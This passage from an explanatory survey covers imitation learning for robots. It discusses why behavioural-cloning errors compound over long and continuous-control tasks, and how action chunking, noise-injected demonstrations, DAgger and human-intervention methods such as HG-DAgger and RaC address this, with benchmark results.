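Length had more effect when it made the task itself harder. In one experiment, a small language model had to complete a string of brackets, closing every open one in the right order. A second model learned to imitate the first, and fell further short of it as the number of brackets to write increased. In a simple driving task, where a collision ends the attempt, the gap grew slightly.

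Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer versions of these tasks need a more complex expert, which makes log|Π| larger. They estimated complexity from the size of the expert network's weights, which grew much more with task length in the bracket task than in the driving task. This fits the explanation, although weight size is a rough measure and the comparison covers only two tasks.

Walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50, so Walker2d is a clean test of the theory but a poor model of housework. The bracket task is probably the better guide to long household jobs, because a robot that has folded one sleeve must then do something different.

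### Whether human demonstrations fit the assumptions

Most robot policies do use one network at every time step. The other assumptions are doubtful when the expert is a person.

A human demonstrator often remembers what they have already done, while many policies receive only the current camera images. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a real-robot task in which the same view can occur at different stages and require different actions, so no policy that acts on the current view alone can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. The VLA π0.5, fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations, succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts, while a system that tracked the stage succeeded in 13.

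Task length matters again when the learner can't represent the expert. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers to copy an expert that knew the full state of the simulation, while the learner had only its three latest observations. They varied H from 50 to 450, normalised the reward for length, and divided the shortfall by the average error in predicting actions. Even after these adjustments, the shortfall of behavioural cloning grew strongly with H. They contrast this with the results of Foster and colleagues on similar tasks, where the shortfall stayed nearly flat. They suggest that errors may grow with length mainly because the learner can't represent the expert, rather than because it has too little data. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

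There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors to grow with the length of the task. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the distance between two policies by comparing their distributions over whole attempts, on a scale where 0 means identical. They construct cases in which the best available policy is within ε² of the expert, but training with log loss selects one whose distance is of the order of ε²H, where H is the number of steps. If ε² is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, for instance, that distance is about 0.1. They also prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid a factor of H in general. A different statistical method can avoid it, but requires too much computation to be practical.

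People aren't deterministic either, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes their demonstrations as noisy. Much of this noise may be harmless, such as which side of a post an operator passes on. It does more harm when an operator sometimes uses a grip that slips twenty seconds later, because the rest of the attempt depends on that grip.

Results from imitating programs may not carry over to imitating people. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, note that policies often fail completely on real robots when they choose one action at a time instead of a sequence of actions (action chunking). They add that this failure is hard to reproduce in simulation, partly because scripted demonstrations differ from human ones. When they built simulated tasks whose scripts imitate key properties of human demonstrations, many of the puzzling real-world effects appeared. The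 success of cloning in Walker2d, where the expert was a deterministic network, is therefore weak evidence about cloning from human teleoperation.

Robot policies often use a loss other than log loss, such as absolute error in ACT. This may matter less, since squared error did about as well as log loss in Walker2d and the driving task. The continuity of real motor commands is a more serious difference, because a clone almost never reproduces a continuous action exactly, so practically every attempt contains a disagreement. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that errors can then grow exponentially with H, and that a large enough error on a few steps can make the motion unstable however small the later errors are.

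A team also can't use the guarantee to decide how many demonstrations to record. For a small network with a million 16-bit weights, a simple count of the possible policies gives a log|Π| of about 11 million. The team would then need nearly 90 million demonstrations before the formula ruled out losing the entire reward. Finer measures of complexity would reduce that number, but the result is more useful for understanding how errors depend on the length of the task.

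### Robot success against task length

The *LADDER* benchmark (2026) measures the effect of task length directly. Its simulated tasks have one to ten subgoals, each of which is to pick up an object and put it somewhere. Most of the longer tasks extend a shorter one in the same scene, with objects of the same size. The low-level policies are VLAs trained on large sets of short demonstrations, such as putting one object in a container, with no demonstrations of the longer tasks.

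The table pools the results from the benchmark's three sets of tasks. In one condition, the policy received the whole instruction at once. In the other, a program with access to the simulator's true state gave it one subgoal at a time, moving to the next only when the policy had achieved the current one. The last column shows what a constant 85.4% success rate per subgoal would give.

| Subgoals | Whole instruction | One subgoal at a time | 85.4% per subgoal |
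|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 27% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 7% | 43% | 62% |
| 4 | 4% | 26% | 53% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 21% |

When the policy is given the whole instruction at once, its success rate falls far faster than multiplying the success rates of the individual stages would predict. Compounding error can't be the only reason, because an instruction that names two objects is unlike the policy's training data even before the policy makes a mistake. Giving the same policy one subgoal at a time more than doubles its success rate on two-subgoal tasks.

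Even with this help, success drops to 11% at five subgoals, whereas an 80% success rate on each subgoal would give 33%. Later subgoals must therefore be harder than the first, despite the chance to retry. Longer tasks have more objects on the table, and some require moving the same object several times. A policy that fails early also tends to stay stuck. In half of the failed attempts, it completed nothing more after the first 28% of the time allowed, and videos show it moving aimlessly or trying to reach the object. These failures look much more like permanent mistakes than mistakes that each waste one step.

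The same drop occurred on real robots. On a WidowX arm, the policy succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts with one subgoal and 1 of 84 with two or three. When a vision-language model supplied the subgoals and checked the camera images after each one, the policy succeeded in 26 of 84.

Success doesn't have to fall rapidly as tasks get longer. In GPT-Policy, the language model GPT-6 Astra selects ready-made robot movements one at a time and looks at a new image after each. The system succeeded in 90% of attempts with one subgoal, 52% with five and 39% with ten, which is roughly what a constant 90% success rate per subgoal would give. However, GPT-Policy isn't a cloned policy, and in simulation it received exact depth measurements that a real robot would have to estimate.

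Policies trained on demonstrations of the long task itself can do much better than LADDER's. *S²-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on the long-task part of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, compared with 98.4% to 99.6% on the other parts, but *LADDER* counts only 1.6 object placements per task in that "long" set. When a real robot had to do eight sorting tasks in a row, the success rate of the base policy in *Long-VLA* (2025) dropped to zero after the seventh. The improved policy completed all eight in nearly 25% of attempts, which is equivalent to a success rate of about 84% on each task.

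Partial credit can hide how much success falls on longer tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 92.5% success on short tasks and 86.6% on clearing a table in three steps, but each completed step in the second task earns a third of a point. Over ten attempts, 86.6% means the robot completed about 26 of 30 steps, so it could have fully cleared anywhere from six to eight tables.

A task's duration alone is a poor guide to how often a policy will succeed. In *Foresight* (2026), ACT policies on one robot arm succeeded in 50% of attempts at arranging objects and 8% of attempts at a precise Lego task, although both kinds of attempt lasted about 1,150 steps. ACT executed actions in chunks of 100, so it made only 12 decisions per attempt. Chunking can't make a long task reliable if each chunk often fails. An 8% success rate over 12 decisions corresponds to only 81% per decision, compared with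 94% for arranging.

A team can find out which kind of problem it has by measuring the success rate of each stage from a scene that a person has set up properly, then multiplying the rates. If the full task succeeds about as often as the product predicts, the stages are failing more or less independently, and the team should work on the weakest one or add retries. If the full task does much worse, the policy is probably leaving each stage in a state that the demonstrations don't cover, or losing track of what it has already done. The team can separate these two causes by testing each stage again from the states in which the policy ended the previous one, with a person telling the policy which stage it is on. If a stage now fails, the team needs demonstrations that start from those states.

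## Why continuous control is harder to imitate than discrete choices

Foster and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if the policy exactly matches the expert throughout most attempts. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, the policy may choose 12.03 degrees where the expert chose 12.04. If mismatches this small occur in most attempts, the guarantee no longer limits how much worse the policy can perform than the expert.

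More data doesn't guarantee that a learner will match an expert's continuous actions exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues consider an expert whose action depends smoothly on a single number between 0 and 1, and a learner that sees n exact examples. The learner's error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case its action is still expected to differ from the expert's every time.

Rounding each action to one of a fixed set of values makes exact agreement possible again, but adds a small rounding error to every action. The results of Simchowitz and colleagues imply that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (H. Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the growth is at most polynomial if the system damps disturbances and the policy meets a smoothness condition. With or without rounding, the outcome depends on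 how much the policy's small errors grow or shrink over later steps.

### A system that amplifies small errors

Suppose x is a machine's distance from where it should be, u is the action, and

$$x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+u(t)$$

Without correction, any deviation x grows by 20% per step. The expert would correct it with the control input u = −0.7x, which halves it at each step. But the expert always starts at x = 0 and stays there, so x and u are both 0 in every frame of every demonstration.

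A policy that chooses u = −0.1x has zero error on these recordings, including held-out ones, and collecting more would not change that. When the policy controls the machine, however, the state follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), so a disturbance of 0.001 grows to 0.12 after 50 steps and about 14 after 100. Under the quadratic bound for discrete actions, doubling the length of a task at most quadruples the loss, whereas here the second 50 steps multiply the deviation by 117. Halving the original disturbance only delays the same deviation by about seven steps.

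A single demonstration from x = 1 would expose the mistake, since the expert chooses −0.7 there and the policy −0.1. The policy doesn't need to learn the response accurately, because with u = −kx, any k between 0.2 and 2.2 makes deviations shrink. Demonstrations spread around zero would therefore be enough, even if somewhat noisy. ALVINN's shifted pictures provided similar examples for the edges of the road.

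### Exponential growth in a stable system

The machine in this example amplifies errors by itself, so one might expect systems that damp them to be safe. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they are not always safe. Their definition of stability compares two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

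$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

In other words, the effects of a different starting point and of each different action fade exponentially. The system x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) meets the definition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.8. If its actions were wrong by 0.001 at every step, the state would never be off by more than 0.005.

That reasoning assumes that the action errors stay the same size. But a policy reacts to the state, so its errors can grow with the deviation. If the expert would choose 0 and the policy chooses 0.3x, the factor rises from 0.8 to 1.1, and deviations grow exponentially as before. A cautious learner could avoid this by choosing u = 0 wherever it has no data.

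Simchowitz and colleagues found a case in which caution doesn't help. It involves two systems, each with its own expert. The state has two parts, p and q, and the action has two parts, u and v. The table uses one of the settings their proof allows.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + v | 0.5q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.9375p − 0.375q |
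| Expert's v | 0.375p | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control input, and each is stable under its own expert, who brings p to zero in one step and halves q. In the demonstrations from this part of the problem, p is always zero, so both experts choose u = −0.375q and v = 0, and q halves in both systems. The recordings are identical, so the learner can't tell which system it will have to control.

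Near zero, a smooth policy that matches the recordings must be approximately u = ap − 0.375q for some constant a. The next p is then (1.25 + a)p in System 1 and (a − 0.9375)p in System 2. Deviations shrink in System 1 only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in System 2 only if a is between −0.0625 and 1.9375, so no value of a works for both. At the best compromise, where a is about −0.156, deviations in p grow by 9.4% per step in either system.

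Doing nothing would have kept both systems stable, but it would not have copied the expert. In System 1, a rise in p normally lowers q, which then brings p back down. The demonstrated action cancels the effect of q on p, which removes this stabilizing feedback. The expert compensates with the term −1.25p, which never shows in the recordings because p is always zero in them.

Something still has to push p away from zero. In the full construction, half of the attempts start in a separate region where the correct first action follows a complicated curve. The expert knows the curve and lands exactly on p = 0. The policy has to estimate the curve from n demonstrations, so it lands slightly off, by an amount of the order of ε_n. The theorem states that some learning method can reduce the imitation error to a constant times ε_n. Yet for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, at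 least one of the possible systems makes the expected extra cost at least

$$C_2\,\min\!\left(1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

where C₂ is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the policy's action and its slope can change with the state. The second term is the level at which the guaranteed growth stops. Below that level, 100 steps multiply the error by about 130. If ε_n shrinks as 1/√n, which is one of the rates the theorem allows, making up for those 100 steps would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. The large errors aren't rare accidents, either. A companion theorem shows that they occur with a probability that does not fall as n grows.

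### Methods the theorem covers and policies that escape it

The theorem applies to a certain kind of policy, however a team trains it. It therefore covers behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, and offline RL, which learns from recorded attempts without making new ones. Knowing the cost function doesn't help the learner, nor does adding noise to the policy's actions if the noise is the same in every state. The theorem doesn't apply if the learner can practise in the system or knows the system's equations, since with the equations it could reject any policy that makes the system unstable.

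More complicated policies can avoid this problem. Take the system x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t), where x is the deviation and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x cancels the deviation within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the system's last response. A policy that picks between the two actions at random soon picks the right one, although each wrong guess multiplies the size of the deviation by 2.4. A deterministic policy without memory can succeed by switching between the two actions in ever narrower bands around zero, but such a policy isn't smooth.

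This isn't a practical way to control a robot, but common robot policies share some of its properties. A policy that executes action chunks bases most of its actions on an earlier state, and a diffusion policy's randomness can vary with the state. Randomness doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, the execution error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the imitation error does.

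### Unstable systems and spread-out demonstrations

When the system itself may amplify disturbances, no learner can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the expert keeps the system under control but the learner's error grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed limit. This holds for every policy, including those with memory, randomness and abrupt jumps. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps, so the result doesn't contradict the tricks that work in one dimension.

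Their positive result assumes that the expert's states at each step form a smooth cloud with little of the data near its edges, that the expert corrects disturbances, and that the expert and the policy are both smooth. Plain cloning then performs worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to H times the imitation error, plus a term for the edges of the cloud, even in unstable systems. This is because, as in the linear example, a smooth policy can't match the expert throughout a cloud of states without roughly matching how the expert's actions change with the state.

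The condition is hard to meet because the states must spread in every direction, and a skilled operator who repeats a task cleanly tends to produce only a narrow band of them. The bound also gets worse as the number of dimensions increases.

### A simulation of the hard case

Simchowitz and colleagues also built a milder, four-dimensional version of System 1. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations, ran it for up to 32 steps, and measured how far the state drifted in the direction where the expert stays at zero. The policy trained by plain cloning with squared error drifted further and further, and this got worse with training even as its held-out loss fell. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time drifted less. Executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced the drift again, and the error did not grow exponentially.

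Random actions, and no action at all, eventually led to less drift than any learned policy. They caused larger errors at first, but the system damped those errors. This is good evidence that the learned policies' own reactions made the errors grow. The measure counts only drift, however, so a policy that acts at random can score well without having learned the task. The cloned and diffusion policies used different networks and training settings, so the comparison between them is not fully controlled.

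### When action chunks stop the growth

The 2025 follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proves that action chunking removes the exponential growth under certain conditions. While the robot executes a chunk, its actions don't respond to the state, so a stable system damps any deviation. When the policy next observes the state, the actions it chooses may amplify the deviation, but only by a limited factor. If the chunk is long enough, the damping outweighs the amplification.

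For example, suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step during a chunk and each new observation multiplies them by at most five. Chunks of 16 steps are long enough to offset this growth, because 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.19, less than a fifth. If each observation multiplied deviations by 25, chunks of 31 steps would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, so chunks can often stay fairly short.

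With such chunks, the rollout error is at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the task. The proof requires the system to be stable without feedback. It also requires each chunk to consist of the actions some policy would take in an imagined system that the policy keeps stable. The imagined system doesn't have to resemble the real one. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action doesn't limit the error in this way.

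Whether a robot meets the first condition depends partly on what its actions specify. If they are target positions, a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target, so two arms that start slightly apart come closer together. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) calculate that in the ideal case, where the arm reaches each target, the worst-case loss from choosing one action at a time grows roughly as H², not exponentially. A command to move by a certain distance protects less against errors, because a wrong one shifts the arm and nothing pulls it back until the policy corrects it.

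The follow-up paper tests the theory on a six-dimensional version of System 1. Every policy imitated the demonstrations almost perfectly, with a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. Error still grew exponentially when policies chose one action at a time, but executing actions in chunks largely prevented this. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a stabilising low-level controller, executing chunks made performance much worse.

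The third test used robomimic's tool-hanging task with position commands. The expert was a trained network that always acted the same way in the same state, and the learners saw the full state, so neither hidden information nor human pauses should have mattered. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions still raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead helped much less. Success fell again when the chunks became very long.

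In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report results that conflict with this one and suggest two other explanations for it. The learners had at most 100 demonstrations, and having so few may have exaggerated compounding error. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and the dataset kept only its successes. Selecting attempts by outcome can make an expert's actions depend on more than the current state.

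### Adding noise while the expert acts

In unstable systems, chunks can't be relied on, so the follow-up paper changes the demonstrations instead:

1. The expert records half of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the other half, a program adds random noise to each action before the system executes it, but the recording keeps the action that the expert intended.
3. The learner trains on both halves by ordinary cloning.

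The noise pushes the system off the expert's usual path, and the next frames show how the expert responds. In the linear example, it would move x away from zero and reveal the response u = −0.7x. Noise also spreads the states most in the directions where disturbances grow fastest, which is where examples are most useful for training the policy.

If the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, the squared rollout error is at most proportional to H/σ² times the squared imitation error, where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise therefore lowers this bound, up to a limit set by the curvature of the system and the policy. The 2^H result assumes that the learner sees only undisturbed demonstrations, so the two results are consistent.

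The clean half of the data is useful because it contains examples of what to do on the expert's path. Noisy recordings alone may contain hardly any, since noise in many dimensions nearly always moves the state some distance from that path.

The experiments used HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, with experts trained by RL and attempts of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, enough noise improved cloning to about the level of DAgger and DART, which collect demonstrations over several rounds, guided by the learner's behaviour. On the humanoid, noise worked more reliably than either method. The recordings had to contain the intended action. When they contained the noisy action instead, the HalfCheetah policy failed badly. The exact share of noisy demonstrations mattered little once there were enough of them.

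Noise also helped on the tool-hanging task, but it combines poorly with long chunks. A policy that receives only the state at the start of a chunk can't predict how the expert will respond to later disturbances, so the expert's corrections appear random given that state. Every expert in the experiments was a program that responded to noise instantly and consistently, so it is unclear how well the method works with people. According to the paper, noise of equal strength in all directions may also not suit highly dexterous robots.

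### What the theorem predicts for a real robot

The lower bound proves that hard systems exist, but it doesn't show whether a particular robot is one of them. Its growth rate of 5% per step comes from the construction used in the proof, and a real robot's errors may grow faster, slower or not at all. The bound does show that, for smooth, deterministic policies, errors can still grow exponentially even when the training loss on the same recordings is lower.

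Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured how errors grow in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, Goyal changed one action by about the size of a policy's typical error, replayed the later actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Goyal counted a gap as growing if it widened at a rate that would at least double it over the period measured.

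Over the first 8 steps, the gap grew in 40% to 85% of states, depending on the task and where the states came from. Over 24 steps, it grew in only 3% to 31% of states, because it typically widened quickly and then levelled off. It clearly shrank in fewer than 7% of states over either period. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped clear growth but rarely made the gap shrink.

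These tasks fit neither theorem neatly. The lower bound involves sustained exponential error growth, but an error that grows for a few steps and then levels off may be enough to spoil a precise insertion. The chunking theorem assumes steady damping, which these tasks don't show. Chunks still work well on some of them, so they probably help for other reasons too.

Lazzati and colleagues looked for those reasons by testing policies that choose one action at a time from an observation several steps old. In their theory, these delayed policies have the same worst-case bound as chunked ones, because an older state has had less time to accumulate errors. The table compares success rates in simulation. The policy in the last column picks a random delay at each step.

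| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Libero tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tasks, acting on older observations explains the whole benefit of action chunks. On tool hanging, it explains only about half, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to combining predictions made from observations of different ages. Random delays matched or beat chunks in three tasks on a real robot arm. Part of the benefit of delay comes from reproducing the demonstrators' pauses.

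Zeng and colleagues wrote programs to act as experts so they could separate the effects of the demonstrator's memory from those of compounding error. When the expert used only the current state, policies generally did best by choosing a new action at every step. When the expert used memory, policies that saw only the last two observations benefited from longer chunks of actions. On a furniture-assembly task, measures to reduce compounding error changed the best chunk length much less than changing the expert did. So a robot that improves with chunking may never have had exponentially growing errors.

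A team can run a version of Goyal's test on its own robot if the robot can return accurately to the same starting state. The team replays a recorded sequence of actions with and without a small, safe error in one action, then repeats the comparison with the policy reacting at every step. If the gap between the two runs closes during the replay but widens when the policy reacts, longer action chunks are a sensible first remedy. If it widens in both cases, the team probably needs demonstrations of recovery from such errors.

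## Correcting the policy in the situations it reaches

The situations missing from a set of demonstrations are hard to list in advance, because they depend on the mistakes the policy will make. A team can find them by running the policy, then have an expert supply the right action for each one.

### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

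1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the team trains a first policy by cloning.
2. The team runs the current policy and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would take there. The system records these actions but doesn't execute them.
4. The team adds the new pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

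In step 2, the expert can also take control at randomly chosen time steps, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps weak early policies from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

Training on all the rounds together is what makes the guarantee possible. Suppose some single policy could imitate the expert across the situations from every round with an average error of ε_N. Results from the theory of online learning show that the policies DAgger trains will, on average, come close to that error, each in the situations it reached itself. At least one of them must do as well as the average. Over H steps, its cost exceeds the expert's by at most

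$$u\,\varepsilon_N H + \text{a constant}$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The number of rounds this requires grows roughly in proportion to uH. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and neural networks don't generally meet this condition.

For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound for cloning, εH², is 1,000, or every step of the task. If the worst mistake loses 50 steps, as a missed collar might, DAgger's bound is 50 plus the constant. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt, u is 1,000 and the bound is no better than cloning's.

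This comparison assumes the same error rate for both methods, but DAgger's dataset also contains awkward recoveries, which may be harder to learn than the expert's usual behaviour. If they raise the error rate to 0.02, DAgger's bound is back to 1,000 even when no mistake loses more than 50 steps.

### A racing game and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human player supplied the steering labels. The policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled frames.

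Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the player's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each button press. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was pressed against one and often got stuck there. When DAgger's policies reached those positions, the expert labelled them with the actions it would take, and the policies learned to get free. The best policy travelled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

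That version let the planner control half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Without the planner's control, the distance was 2,980. The difference is small, but Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional control got Mario unstuck early on and so produced more varied data.

### Why labelling is hard for people

A planning program can label thousands of frames consistently, but a person labelling them has to choose each action without feeling its effect, often in a situation they would never have got into.

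Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. While the policy flew the drone, the pilot moved a joystick to record the correct commands, but the joystick had no effect on the drone. Pilots could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but without feedback they often turned too hard. They also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. To reduce these errors, the team added a line to the camera picture to show roughly where each command would send the drone, and let pilots label recordings played at a third of normal speed.

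DAgger also requires labels in situations that lead to a crash. The pilot could take over or force a landing for safety, so the dataset covered only the situations before the pilot intervened. The guarantee still holds if the policy can learn to stay within the safe region.

After three rounds, the drone avoided every obstacle in the eleven indoor layouts used for training. In a sparse wood, it flew about 50 metres between failures, while the pilot had flown more than 220 metres without hitting a tree. About 29% of the failures happened because the camera's view was too narrow, typically when the drone turned away from one tree and hit another beside it. More labels can't fix these failures, because the obstacle is outside the camera's view.

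Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared labelling a policy's rollouts with giving more demonstrations. Ten people taught a robot arm to separate one block from a cluster of four. Each first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 rollouts of the policy, using a mouse while watching a half-speed video. The order of these last two tasks varied between participants. Policies trained on all 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained on the first 20 demonstrations and the 40 labelled rollouts.

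Five of the participants later tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the labelling tool. The correlation between their labels and their original movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. The labels evidently missed much of what people would have done with the controller. The labelled situations were also more varied, and some required backing up or sharp changes of direction, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

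Even with perfect labels, DAgger doesn't always do better than cloning. Laskey and colleagues compared the two in 100 simulated grid worlds, with an optimal program as the expert. DAgger did better when the policy was a linear model that couldn't represent the expert, but the two did equally well with deep decision trees. In another simulation, a moving object became four times as heavy in a region the expert never entered. DAgger's early policies strayed into that region, so its linear policy had to compromise between two ways of steering and never matched the expert, although cloning did.

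### Taking over from the policy

In an *intervention*, a person takes control from the running policy, and the system records their actions as training data. The person feels the effect of each action, as in an ordinary demonstration, but starts from a situation the policy has reached.

In *HG-DAgger*, a human-gated version of DAgger by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), the policy drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, returns the system to safety and hands back control. Only the frames recorded under human control go into the dataset. Kelly and colleagues argue that the original DAgger's random switching between person and policy feels like a delay in the controls, which leads people to overcorrect.

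Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. Cloning on 10,000 labelled frames produced the initial policy, and each method then added as many as 2,000 more frames in each of five rounds. In equal amounts of test driving, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers caution that there was too little test driving for statistical confidence. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time.

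Takeovers can also show when a policy is likely to need help. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks as one policy and recorded how much their outputs differed whenever the driver stepped in. They averaged the last quarter of these readings to get a warning threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was about twelve times as high when the car started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it.

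### Learning from the absence of a takeover

HG-DAgger doesn't use what happens while the person is only watching, although a decision not to intervene is also informative. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning, in which the learner estimates how good each action is in each situation. It is trained to rate the actions the expert let pass as good enough, the situation at a takeover as bad, and the expert's actions during the takeover as a near-optimal way to recover. A car trained this way can learn both to keep away from the edge of the track and to return from it. In driving tests, the learner needed only a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, to learn to avoid collisions.

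The expert steps in only when the driving is no longer acceptable, so the learner finds out what is good enough but not what is best. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how people decide to intervene and reports learning from a handful of interventions.

Such methods depend on interpreting takeovers correctly. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs, and trained separate networks by reinforcement learning to estimate how promising each situation and action was. The robot's latest action was typically no worse before a takeover than at other times, but progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. In manipulation, a method that blames the last action before a takeover may therefore penalise the wrong one. This may be less of a problem in driving, where a person who sees the car start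 to skid probably reacts faster.

### Recovering before correcting

An operator who takes over usually tries to finish the task from wherever the robot is. For example, if the policy has jammed a hanger against a shirt collar, the operator may wiggle the hanger in from that angle. The policy then has to learn a difficult movement from a position it may rarely reach again.

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead requires operators to return the robot to a familiar position before completing the current stage of the task. They must also end the episode after the intervention, because otherwise the policy would start later stages from situations that a person had partly created, which may differ from those it reaches by itself.

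To make the first rule easier to follow, the operator's screen shows a heat map of where the grippers went in the original demonstrations. The operator takes over by pressing a button on the hand controller, and the robot follows the controller's movements from that moment, so the operator doesn't have to match the robot's pose first. Training uses the full demonstrations, the human parts of the interventions and any rollouts that succeeded without help. It leaves out the policy's own actions in rollouts that needed help, so the policy isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

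The method relies on recovery being easier than the task. A hanger fits into a collar in only a few ways, but the robot can back off to many positions and try again. Suppose each try succeeds 60% of the time and the robot recovers from 90% of its failures. With up to three tries, it succeeds 89% of the time, although it is no better at inserting the hanger on any one try.

On a real two-armed robot, RaC hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts after training on five hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with an earlier system that reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and policies differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the corrections. In the team's own shirt-hanging tests, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and it outperformed HG-DAgger-style interventions. These comparisons count only the data people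 recorded, not rollouts that succeeded without help, although an operator had to be ready to step in during those too.

In a simulated assembly task, the team tested the rules separately. Ending the episode after an intervention improved results even without the first rule. When operators could correct as they liked, they recorded three to ten frames of advancing the task for every frame of recovery, compared with between one and two under the first rule. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a sample from DROID, a large public robot dataset, only 3.68% of episodes included any.

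### What corrections leave unsolved

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used expert operators' corrections to help train a vision-language-action model to assemble boxes and make espresso. They call an intervention "a disruptive event" and warn that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle aspects of behaviour such as speed. They used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

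This is the team's judgement from experience, but one of its experiments offers some support. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team used only the robot's own attempts and reinforcement learning, with no corrections. Items folded per hour rose by about 50% over two rounds. Speed is hard to improve through corrections because a slow fold has no moment at which it goes wrong, and an operator who takes over may well be slower than the policy.

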